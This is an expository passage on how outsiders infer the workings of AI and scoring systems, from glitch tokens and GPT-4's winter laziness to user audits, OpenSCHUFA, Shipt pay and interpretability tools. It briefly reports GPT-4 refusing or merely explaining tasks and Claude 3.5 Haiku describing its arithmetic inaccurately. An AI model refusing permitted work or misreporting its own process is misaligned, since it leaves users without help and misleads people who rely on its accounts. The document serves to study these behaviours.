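Users who suspected that Claude was reasoning less were largely right. The lower default effort reduced its reasoning, and the memory bug discarded reasoning it had already done. Those who blamed the model were wrong, at least about the faults that Anthropic identified. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models were not at fault. Programmers could have tested this by sending requests directly to the same models, without Claude Code, because the three changes did not affect direct requests. If a task had gone well there and badly in Claude Code, with the same effort setting, they would have had good reason to suspect the surrounding software.

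The theory that Anthropic was saving computing power is harder to judge because it concerns the company's motives. Anthropic denied it, but the switch to medium effort made Claude generate less text while reasoning, which probably saved computing power as well as time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes the company's admission that demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. The memory bug doesn't fit the theory well, because it kept removing text that Anthropic's servers would otherwise have stored and reused, so requests took more computing power to process. Internal messages might show why managers chose medium effort, but only Anthropic has them, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

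Anthropic's list also leaves part of Laurenzo's complaint unexplained, since the list begins on 4 March and she dated the decline to February. In a further discussion, a user took Cherny to be saying that Claude sometimes gave too little reasoning to a task when it set the amount itself. That problem is not on the list either. There may have been another cause, or the decline may have started later than Laurenzo thought, but outsiders do not have the records to tell which.

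Outsiders get better evidence by asking a chatbot the same questions every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with Claude models in September 2026. On six days, Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its knowledge instead of its usual answer, January. On the same days, its comments were 16% longer and it gave slightly lower scores to the political reforms in the questions. A model's statements about its own knowledge are unreliable, but the other differences suggest that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name. An occasional user would have had little chance of noticing, and even the daily questions could not show what had changed or why.

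### Glitch tokens

Sometimes the evidence that explains a chatbot's strange behaviour is outside the company. Glitch tokens, for example, are odd strings that came from obscure parts of the public internet, and people who spent time there were the most likely to recognise them.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, determines the list of possible tokens before the model's training begins. It starts with very small units and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, so a string that is common enough in the sample gets its own token. If that string hardly ever occurs in the model's training text, the model never learns to use the token.

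In January 2023, researchers found a large set of tokens that models such as GPT-3 could not handle, and their list soon grew to about 140. When they asked GPT-3 to repeat these strings, it sometimes insulted them or introduced itself as Steve. ChatGPT sometimes responded as if "DevOnline" meant an octopus or a spider. The researchers posted the list online and started looking for where the strings came from, and readers joined in.

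Several of the strangest tokens, including SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan, were the names of Reddit users who had posted huge numbers of comments in a community that counted upwards. Others came from Minecraft error logs, the code of an online shop and Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. One Japanese token was part of a word meaning "thirty-one". A reader explained that the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins had once sponsored a dungeon in Puzzle & Dragons full of puns on its 31 flavours. Like the woman who remembered where the dog photographs came from, the reader knew something about the model's origins that people were unlikely to learn by questioning GPT-3.

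Other guesses about the tokens' origins failed. The researchers found the string "cffffcc" in the titles of some YouTube playlists and got no further. Someone later searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, for the shorter token "cffff" and found it in World of Warcraft chat logs, where it is part of a code for coloured text. Another token was a pair of Japanese characters, which the researchers had traced to a cartoon about racehorses through an image search. In OpenWebText, the characters were often just the end of a word borrowed from English, such as the Japanese for "blockchain". Searching the text was more reliable than trying to recognise the tokens, but it required a copy of the data, and OpenAI had not published the original.

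Knowing where a string came from does not explain why it causes trouble, since models handle countless other usernames without difficulty. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find tokens that training has neglected by looking at the model's weights. Each token has its own list of weights, called an embedding. In many models, training mostly changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text, so the embeddings of neglected tokens tend to stay small or shrink towards zero. For other models, Land and Bartolo take some tokens that they know to be unused, average their embeddings to get a reference u, and compare every token's embedding A with it:

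distance = 1 − (A · u) / (‖A‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 if A and u point in the same direction, which suggests that the model had little or no training on the token. Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model to repeat them. The model should be very likely to repeat an ordinary token, so they count the suspicion as confirmed if the model never gives the token a probability of at least 1%.

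OLMo's training data is public, so the method could be checked against it. The measures closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. Testing the most suspicious 2% of tokens (993 of 49,575) confirmed 175 problem tokens, about 92% of the 191 confirmed by testing them all.

A comparison between models suggests that the problem is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-J has the same tokenizer as GPT-2 but was trained on different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 neglected tokens in GPT-J, including SolidGoldMagikarp, but only 49 in one version of GPT-2, not including SolidGoldMagikarp. The developers of GPT-NeoX used the same collection of text for the tokenizer and the model, and that model had only 10 neglected tokens.

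The automatic method is much better than forum readers at finding glitch tokens, at least when a model's weights are public. Some models have a quarter of a million tokens, far too many for people to try by hand. But to learn where a string came from, which the method does not reveal, people still need to search the training text or find someone who recognises the string.

### GPT-4's winter break

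In late 2023, users began to complain that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving shorter answers than before or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was not intentional. This made the complaints more puzzling, but the model's input may still have changed, because the hidden instructions that accompany a conversation often include the date. A user replied that if the model was given the date and imitated people, it might be less useful in winter.

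There were many other possible explanations. Another reply asked whether users had come to expect more. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* pointed out that shorter answers would save OpenAI money, and mentioned routine retraining as a possible cause of earlier changes in GPT-4. The update of 11 November may also have been the cause, because Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* dates the complaints to the weeks after an OpenAI event on 6 November.

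Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested the winter theory by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 954 times. In half of the runs Lynch told the model it was May, and in the other half that it was December. In Lynch's post, which Willison quotes, the May replies averaged 4,298 characters and the December replies 4,086, about 5% fewer. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the month made no difference, was below 0.000000228.

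Others were less successful in reproducing Lynch's result. Ximalaya Technology Team describes an attempt with 80 replies per month that gave a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This attempt was probably by Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, who wrote in a 12 December post reproduced by Science Times (2023) that the effect "still" did not appear "at N=240". However, TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* mentions an independent reproduction.

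To judge how much a failed replication counts against Lynch, we need to know how often it would fail if the effect were real. Lynch's p-value corresponds to a gap of about 5.2 standard errors. The gap was 212 characters, so one standard error was about 41. For two groups of n replies each,

standard error = standard deviation × √(2/n)

With n = 477, the standard deviation of the lengths comes to about 630 characters. If December really shortens replies by 212 characters, experiments of different sizes would do as follows:

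| Replies per month | Standard error (characters) | Expected gap in standard errors | Chance of p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 100 | 2.1 | 56% |
| 120 | 82 | 2.6 | 74% |
| 240 | 58 | 3.7 | 96% |

An experiment with 80 replies per month would miss a real effect of this size 44% of the time, and if there were no effect, it would correctly find none 95% of the time. Someone who knows only that the experiment found no significant effect should therefore roughly halve the odds that the effect is real. The exact p-value, 0.089, is more informative. It corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard errors, which is closer to the 2.1 expected from Lynch's result than to zero. If the December replies were shorter in this experiment too, this result slightly supports Lynch's.

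Arawjo's larger attempt is stronger evidence. If "N=240" means 240 replies per month, it had a 96% chance of detecting an effect the size Lynch found, and its failure should divide the odds of such an effect by about 22. If 240 was the total for both months, the chance was 74% and the failure should divide the odds by only 3.6. A smaller effect is harder to exclude, since even 240 replies per month would have detected a difference half that size only 45% of the time.

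Arawjo also objected that Lynch had used a t-test, which assumes normally distributed data, on lengths that were not normally distributed. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that a more suitable test of Arawjo's data found no difference. The objection about normality matters less than it might seem, because a t-test mainly needs the averages to be roughly normally distributed, and averages of 477 replies usually are unless a few replies are enormously long. A bigger weakness is that every reply answered the same prompt.

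 954 replies can measure very precisely what happens with one programming task and still reveal little about any other.

Even if GPT-4 did write less when it received a December date, that would not establish the cause. The winter break theory holds that the model learned from human writing that people slow down in December. Lynch compared only two dates, and almost any change of date can alter a model's output. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six models on the same questions, changing only the date, which ranged from 2024 to 2026. Between two dates, the length of an answer changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Some answers grew and others shrank, so these figures are not directly comparable with Lynch's 5% gap between averages. But they show why an experimenter should also compare May with June, or one day in December with another.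 For one small model, January dates altered the output five times as much as a typical date did, while for two others the year affected the output more than the month.

If models had all learned the same seasonal habits from people, their good and bad days should tend to coincide. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, looked for such patterns by giving nine models every date in 2024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed with the date but showed no consistent trend over the year (the median correlation was 0.02). Any two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on only 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. The theory could still be true of GPT-4, which was not among these models, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model writes long answers.

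A better experiment would use many tasks and all twelve months. If only December stood out, the experimenter could separate the effect of winter from that of the holidays by telling the model it was in Australia, where December falls in summer but still has holidays. Even then, the cause might not be a habit learned from human writing. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the training text might be less detailed in December than in May, but that the small difference could also be due to chance. Investigating further would require comparing the December and May texts in GPT-4's training data, or training a model on text with the dates changed, and only OpenAI had the data.

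The theory also doesn't easily explain the original complaints, which began in November and included refusals to do the work at all. Fortune (2024) reported in February that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected ChatGPT to be much less lazy from then on. By then the holidays were over and OpenAI had had two months to work on the problem, so either could have explained an improvement.

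## Inferring a system's rules from many people's tests and records

When users complain about a chatbot separately, someone else has to find the pattern in their complaints. Organised projects look for patterns themselves, usually in one of two ways. In a user audit, ordinary people test a system, report what it does and build on each other's results. In a data donation project, people hand over records of decisions a system has already made about them, such as credit scores or delivery pay, and analysts search the combined records for patterns.

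Testing works well when anyone can submit an input and immediately see whether the output is wrong. But people can't tell from one loan refusal whether the decision was wrong, and applicants can rarely reapply many times, changing one entry each time. For decisions like Ana's, outsiders may have only the records to work from.

### Testing a system together

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the preview kept showing only Madland. Twitter used an algorithm to crop pictures for previews, and other users began to test it. Many put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at opposite ends of one picture, with so much blank space between them that the preview had room for only one face. The preview showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom.

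Swapping the faces ruled out a simple preference for the top of the picture, but users suggested that the algorithm might respond to contrast, a smile or glasses. One proposed lightening Obama's face and darkening McConnell's, then comparing two versions of the same man. This is a better test of skin colour because the smile and glasses stay the same.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied 17,984 tweets about this case and three others. The art project ImageNet Roulette labelled photographs of people, often offensively. The app Portrait AI redrew people as figures in European paintings and tended to make them white. Apple Card, a credit card, gave some husbands much higher limits than their wives. The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest by their role in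 the audit:

| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing a cause | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Giving evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spreading information | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Adding wider context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacting emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

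The program was 88% accurate, so the smallest shares are rough. The 0.1% for ImageNet Roulette is about four tweets. Some of the evidence was also accidental, since many Portrait AI users were just sharing their portraits. Still, very few tweets proposed a cause. This need not limit an audit, because thousands of people can test one good hypothesis. In every case, at least 86% of participants posted only once.

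Li and colleagues believe that emotional reactions, though they reveal nothing about how an algorithm works, helped to attract journalists and regulators, who could demand answers. In October 2020 Twitter explained that its algorithm looked for the parts of a picture most likely to draw people's eyes. This was the first hint of a mechanism, though users had found much of the behavioural explanation by themselves. Twitter stopped using the algorithm in May 2021.

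The Apple Card audit had much weaker evidence. It began when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples told similar stories. These could not establish whether the algorithm discriminated, because nobody could resubmit an application with only the sex changed, and the public did not know which other inputs differed between husband and wife. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that it did not collect applicants' sex. About a year and a half later, New York's financial regulator found no illegal discrimination and blamed poor management of the card's launch. The journalist Liz O'Sullivan thought the regulator's methods fell far short of a modern audit and remained sure that the algorithm discriminated.

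In all four cases, the results were also scattered. The 2,408 Apple Card tweets belonged to 2,071 separate conversations, so a user could easily repeat a test without knowing that someone else had done it, or miss a result that contradicted their own.

### Guiding testers and checking their reports

WeAudit is a website designed to keep the work of testing AI image generators in one place. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides an audit into six activities. Users explore prompts, inspect the images, reflect on them in light of their own experience and report any problem. Other people then discuss and verify the report. On the report form, users describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed.

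In the main trial, 45 students at an American university tested the image generator Stable Diffusion and wrote 164 reports. They spent most of their time comparing two prompts side by side, and 74% of the reports covered these comparisons. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until seeing that the images for "Indian people" were of much better quality.

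WeAudit also offers examples from earlier audits by experts. Students who looked at more of them reported more problems per prompt, with a correlation of 0.77, but often submitted close variations on what they had just read. After seeing an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles, one student reported on professional and unprofessional head shots. Users attached 205 labels for the group a problem affected, and 69% of these were for race or gender. The website listed neglected topics, and 12 students said that seeing what others had covered nudged them towards less explored ones, but a large gap remained between race and gender and the other topics. Testers who start from the same examples are like voters with correlated errors, so 45 of them explore much less ground than 45 independent testers would.

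In the verification step, 84 online workers judged whether the reports were clear and whether they understood why the images seemed harmful to the reporter. On average, 80% said they did understand why. For a few reports, most workers did not, although every member of the research team did. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from minorities with few members among the workers.

The procedure has another weakness, which a more diverse group would not remove. Image generators give different results each time, so a difference between two prompts may be due to chance. Suppose each of two prompts produces a bad image 30% of the time, and a user generates four images with each. In about 24% of such comparisons, one prompt will produce at least two more bad images than the other. Verifiers who look at the same eight images will see the same false pattern. To find out whether a difference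 is real, someone has to run both prompts again, preferably many times.

All ten AI practitioners the researchers interviewed found the reports useful, and some wanted to add the side-by-side comparison to their own tools. But every student used WeAudit, so the trial does not show how many of the problems they would have found with an ordinary image generator.

### Using reported causes to repair a model

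Researchers can also ask people who notice a failure what caused it. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect glasses in photographs of celebrities, with over 99% accuracy. They showed each online worker three photographs the model had got wrong, and collected 163 short reports on why it might have failed.

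Their tool, Deblinder, picks out common phrases from such reports and arranges them by meaning, so that "frames" appears near "rims". Developers can open the reports behind a phrase and group them under a hypothesis. When ten AI practitioners tried it, seven suspected glasses with thin, clear or no rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes. They had all read the same reports, so their agreement is better evidence of what the reports contained than of how the model behaves.

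Counting reports is not enough to establish a cause, because the workers only saw failures. Suppose 60 of 160 reports mention clear frames, a share of 37.5%. If 37.5% of all the glasses in the photographs have clear frames, the model does no worse on them. If only 10% do, we can compare the odds:

(0.375 / 0.625) ÷ (0.10 / 0.90) = 5.4

The model then fails about 5.4 times as often on clear frames as on others. But the frames may not be the cause, since people with clear frames may have worn them lower on their noses.

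Deblinder supports a test for each problem. Developers can search for new photographs of people with clear frames and count how often the model is wrong. They can also darken only the frames in one photograph and run the model again. If the answer changes, the frames made a difference in that case.

Cabrera and colleagues then tested whether the reports could help improve the model. They retrained it on subsets of the original photographs, adding one of three sets to each subset: 600 more of the original photographs, 644 new photographs of people with and without glasses, or 673 new photographs chosen for the most common reported problems, such as clear glasses and covered faces. The third set gave the best results at almost every subset size, although the benefit shrank as the subsets grew. The second set also gave better results than the first, so some of the improvement came just from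 having new photographs, and the reports' contribution is fairly measured by comparing the third set with the second.

That difference is good evidence that the reports pointed to real gaps in the training data. It doesn't establish each proposed cause, because the third set mixed several problems and other kinds of difficult photographs might also have helped. Developers can sometimes repair a model without knowing exactly how it failed.

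The practitioners thought the method would suit tasks where ordinary people understand the input and can tell when the output is wrong. They expected it to work badly for financial data, because someone reading a credit record usually cannot tell whether the score is wrong.

### German credit scores

The credit agency SCHUFA scores people in Germany for banks, shops, phone companies and others. In 2018 it held data on about 67 million people, and German courts treated its formula as a trade secret. That year, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, two campaigning organisations, launched OpenSCHUFA to work out the formula from outside. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* (2018) asked people to request a free copy of their record, wait some weeks for it to arrive by post, and upload it with some demographic information.

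Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA but only about 3,000 donated records. Data journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk converted the records into a table. They analysed roughly 2,000 of them, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*.

Some donors had poor scores although SCHUFA had recorded no debts or defaults against them. Open Knowledge Foundation took this as proof that the scoring was broken, but a score predicts future payment, and some people who have always paid their bills will later default. To find out whether the low scores were mistakes, the analysts would have needed to track which donors later repaid their debts.

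SCHUFA also knew very little about many of the people it scored. Köppen (2020) reports in *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important* that SCHUFA had at most three pieces of business information on almost a quarter of the donors. Younger men had worse scores than older men.

The most solid finding was that a person's score could differ between versions of the score. SCHUFA offered several versions at once, and a customer such as a bank could still be using an old one. In one case, two versions differed by up to 10%. The analysts did not need a representative sample to establish this, because both scores were for the same person with the same history. For that person, the result of an application could depend on which version the bank used.

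*MA Social bias in scoring* summarizes a later master's thesis that analyzed the same data more carefully. The thesis compared donors who were similar in other recorded respects and found that older people had clearly better scores. Women had slightly better scores than men in older versions, but this difference almost vanished in version 3. Living in the former East Germany had no clear effect. The two statistical methods gave conflicting results on whether age mattered more in version 2 or version 3 of the bank score, so there is no reliable estimate of the size of even the strongest effect.

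Nobody recovered the formula, and Open Knowledge Foundation could not tell how much each factor counted or whether SCHUFA used the factors separately or in combination. The trade journal *bank und markt* was unimpressed in *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), citing SCHUFA's calculation that the sample covered 0.0042% of the people on its files.

### How much 2,000 records can reveal

That percentage matters less than it seems to. In a random sample from a large population, precision depends on the number of records and hardly at all on the share of the population. For a proportion p among n people,

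standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the true proportion is usually within about two standard errors (more exactly, 1.96 for a 95% interval). With 2,000 random records and a proportion near one half, the margin is about 2 percentage points, whether the population is a million or 67 million.

Small groups are a bigger problem. Suppose 2,000 people who applied to Ana's bank donate their records. 40 of them (2%) had recently arrived from abroad, and the bank refused 20 of those 40. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/40) = 0.079, so the margin is about 15 points and the true refusal rate could be from 35% to 65%. If the bank refused 40% of the other donors, analysts could not tell whether it treated newcomers differently. To reduce the margin to 5 points, they would need about 384 newcomers, and therefore about 19,200 donated records.

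Analysts also tend to look at many attributes. If they test 50 attributes that have no effect and accept any result with a p-value below 0.05, they should expect two or three false discoveries. They can guard against this by searching for patterns in half of the records and testing those patterns on the other half, but each half would then include only about 20 newcomers.

These calculations assume a random sample, and donors choose themselves. *Bank und markt* suspected that they were mostly people with less than first-class ratings. Suppose the bank really refuses 30% of newcomers and 30% of everyone else, and people it refused are four times as likely to donate as people it accepted. The share of refusals among the donated records is then

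(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7) = 63%

in both groups. The refusal rate is badly wrong, but the comparison between the groups is still right. Now suppose a newspaper reports that the bank mistreats newcomers, and this makes refused newcomers eight times as likely to donate. Their apparent refusal rate rises to 77%, and analysts find a gap of 14 points that does not exist. Collecting more records in the same way would only make them more confident of it.

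Open Knowledge Foundation had planned to appeal to groups missing from its data. This can correct a shortage of pensioners, for example, but not a tendency for pensioners with bad scores to donate data more often than those with good ones. To correct that tendency, a project needs records from people who did not volunteer, or at least a trustworthy figure for the overall refusal rate in each group.

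A different kind of error occurs when the records omit an input or when inputs are correlated. In the OpenSCHUFA data, age was associated with employment, family status and income. Older people have also had more time to build up a credit history, so a formula that never uses age could still give young people worse scores by rewarding old accounts. To tell whether a formula uses age or the length of a credit history, analysts would need data on enough older people with short histories, such as recent immigrants, and there may again be only 40 of them.

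A leak at another German agency, Infoscore, revealed much more directly how people were scored. In heise online's *Major data leak*, the activist Lilith Wittmann reports that being 50 instead of 25 added 15 points and being a woman added 11. Donated records could at best have provided estimates of these numbers, with wide margins of error.

Finally, the rules may change while people are still collecting records. When new European data protection rules took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA began to send people much less information, and OpenSCHUFA could no longer use the donations. An unannounced change to the model can do more damage, because analysts carry on and get a misleading result. Suppose Ana's bank refused 14 of 20 newcomers before it replaced its model and 6 of 20 afterwards. The combined refusal rate of 50% describes neither model. If analysts discover the date of the change, they can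 separate the two rates, 70% and 30%, but each is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### Measuring a change in pay

It helps people to know a system's old rule and the date it changed. The American delivery company Shipt used to pay its workers $5 plus 7.5% of the cost of each order. In 2020 it was replacing this formula with an unpublished algorithm. Dan Calacci, a PhD student at MIT, worked with the labour organisation Coworker.org to build a chatbot to which workers could text their pay records. The chatbot transcribed and analysed each record straight away.

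The analysis compared each payment with what the worker would have received for the same order under the old formula. For a $120 order, the old formula gives $5 + $9 = $14, so a worker who received $12.46 would have lost 11%. Because each comparison uses the same order, a change in what customers were buying cannot explain the difference.

*Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* reports that the project gathered 6,503 data points from 213 workers, 41% of whom were earning less than before. An earlier MIT Media Lab analysis of 94 workers had found the same percentage. Workers whose pay fell earned an average of 11% less per trip. Across all workers, however, pay rose by about $0.99 per order, which was consistent with Shipt's statement that average pay had stayed much the same. The company and the workers who complained could therefore both be right, which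 only individual workers' records could show.

If the 213 workers had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 41% would be about 7 percentage points. The 6,503 data points do not make it much smaller, because each worker supplied about 30 and a worker's orders tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between orders from the same worker were 0.2, then by the formula for correlated votes the data points would hold as much information as about 940 independent ones. The workers had also volunteered, so those with falling pay may have been more likely to take part.

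The project could not explain why some workers lost pay. MIT Media Lab suggested that the algorithm was "systematically under-paying certain workers". Shipt told Gizmodo that the new model took better account of effort, including drive time, peak shopping hours and the number of products. The project recorded each order's cost, date, pay, tip, promotional pay and any late delivery, but not the drive time or the number of products. The workers who lost pay may have had short drives and small orders, as Shipt's explanation would predict, or they may have received less for the same effort. The records are consistent with both explanations. Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe the workers' aim as transparency about wages and the algorithm, but the workers learned much more about their wages than about the algorithm.

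A later project had far more data on each worker. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues worked with drivers and trade union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK, from before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing. They found that after the change, drivers earned less and spent more time waiting for work, while Uber kept a larger cut. Pay also became less predictable and more unequal between drivers.

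The drivers supplied about 230 times as many trips as the Shipt workers supplied orders, but there were only 45 more drivers than Shipt workers. The trips describe each driver's experience in great detail, but they don't make the drivers much more representative of the workforce. The comparison is also less direct than Shipt's because it compares trips before the change with different trips after it. Demand or the number of drivers may also have changed, which could account for some of the extra waiting. A record of what a driver earned also doesn't show how the algorithm chose that amount.

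### Recovering a rule and contesting a decision

Whether more records would reveal a complete rule depends on how complicated the rule is. Suppose a score depends on twelve criteria, each with five categories. If the rule simply adds up points, analysts must find one starting score, plus four differences for each criterion, or 1 + 12 × 4 = 49 numbers. With exact scores and all the inputs, 49 well-chosen records are enough. But if the criteria can interact in any way, each of the 5¹² possible combinations, about 244 million, could have its own score. Modern AI models allow many interactions, so pooled records usually reveal only a few broad patterns. Even a complete table of scores would be only a behavioural explanation, since different computations could produce the same table.

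SCHUFA has since published much more about its scoring. In March 2026, it replaced six industry scores based on about 100 criteria with a single score based on twelve, according to the German paper Hallo Wochenende. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, includes complaints from people who still can't tell why their rating fell, although SCHUFA calls the new score completely transparent. One person had more than €300,000 available, no debts and a score of 695 out of 999. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated the normal circumstances of young people as risks. The federation chose striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

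Another person asked what their home had to do with their finances. They were asking for a justification, which the exact number of points for each year at an address would not provide.

A behavioural explanation can still be enough to contest a decision. Twitter's users could repeat their tests in front of anyone who doubted them, and a Shipt worker could compare each payment with what the old formula would have paid. Ana has less evidence. If donated records suggest that the bank refuses people with new addresses unusually often, she has a good reason to ask for a review, but the pattern doesn't establish that her address decided her case. The bank could check by running her application again with an older address. If it won't, she can report the pattern to a regulator with the power to investigate. In the Apple Card case, a few days of complaints on Twitter were enough to start an investigation,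 though they were far too weak as evidence to decide its result.

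## What technical methods reveal inside a model

Someone with a model's weights can record and change its activations while it runs, which may distinguish computations that look the same from outside. To interpret the activations, people can use sparse autoencoders, which try to split an activation into parts that people can name; attribution graphs, which trace how such parts combine to produce one answer; and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in English.

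### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one by one reveals little about the model. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and one direction can involve many neurons. Researchers try to find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, which is a separate, much simpler network.

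Its input is an activation from one layer of the model, a list of numbers x. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which should be zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by its feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂ of the original activation. Training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible, on average over a huge number of activations:

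loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise small strengths paired with long directions would make the penalty meaningless.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4). Two features that point along the axes can rebuild it with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. One feature that points in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the error term is zero for both, and the single feature has the lower total loss because its penalty is smaller.

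The loss has no term for meaning, so people or other AI models label the features afterwards by looking at the texts in which each one is strongest. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The researchers checked whether the concept was present when a feature was active, and whether changing the feature changed the output as expected from its label. Only the second check shows that the feature affects what the model does.

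Researchers measure the quality of a reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active at a time on average. In the largest, 65% of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working ones. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete, so failing to find a feature for nationality, for example, would not prove that a model ignores nationality.

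A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well while using the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading designs could recover 3,200 known directions from artificial activations, each built from about 20 of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as happens in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. But the best design found only 43% of the directions and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. If a bank's model had learned something about a small group of applicants, such as recent immigrants, an autoencoder could easily miss it.

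Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they kept some parts at or near random starting values. The partly random versions scored about as well as the ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. A good score on the standard tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the parts the model uses. The features can still be meaningful, because in one version each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random start, far enough to lean towards a real concept.

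### Attribution graphs and the sum 36 + 59

Explaining an answer requires knowing which features are active and how they affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs to show these effects. A language model has attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. The researchers trained a large set of features to reproduce the output of the neuron layers, again with an error term and a sparsity penalty. They then replaced the neurons with these features to create a replacement model.

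To study one prompt, they add the difference between the replacement and the original back in as "error nodes", so that both give exactly the same output. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The effect of one feature on another is then

effect = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

and all the effects on a feature add up to its input. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the points in the graph and about 80% of the behaviour that the graph explained. People then label what remains, group similar features together, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

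Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two computations running in parallel. One estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

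When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. The reply is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the rest describes the method children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a different process, and nothing in training forced the explanation to match the process.

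Most people would probably accept the model's account, because it describes how they would do the sum themselves. Testing more sums would not help much, since both methods give the right answer. Mistakes could provide a clue, because forgetting to carry makes the answer ten too low, whereas a poor estimate could make it ten too low or ten too high. But such mistakes could at most be evidence against the school method, and people would still have to come up with the idea of two parallel computations.

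The graphs also led the researchers to discover that the model used the same feature for sums and for dates of publication, which outsiders would have been unlikely to find. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year became 1998.

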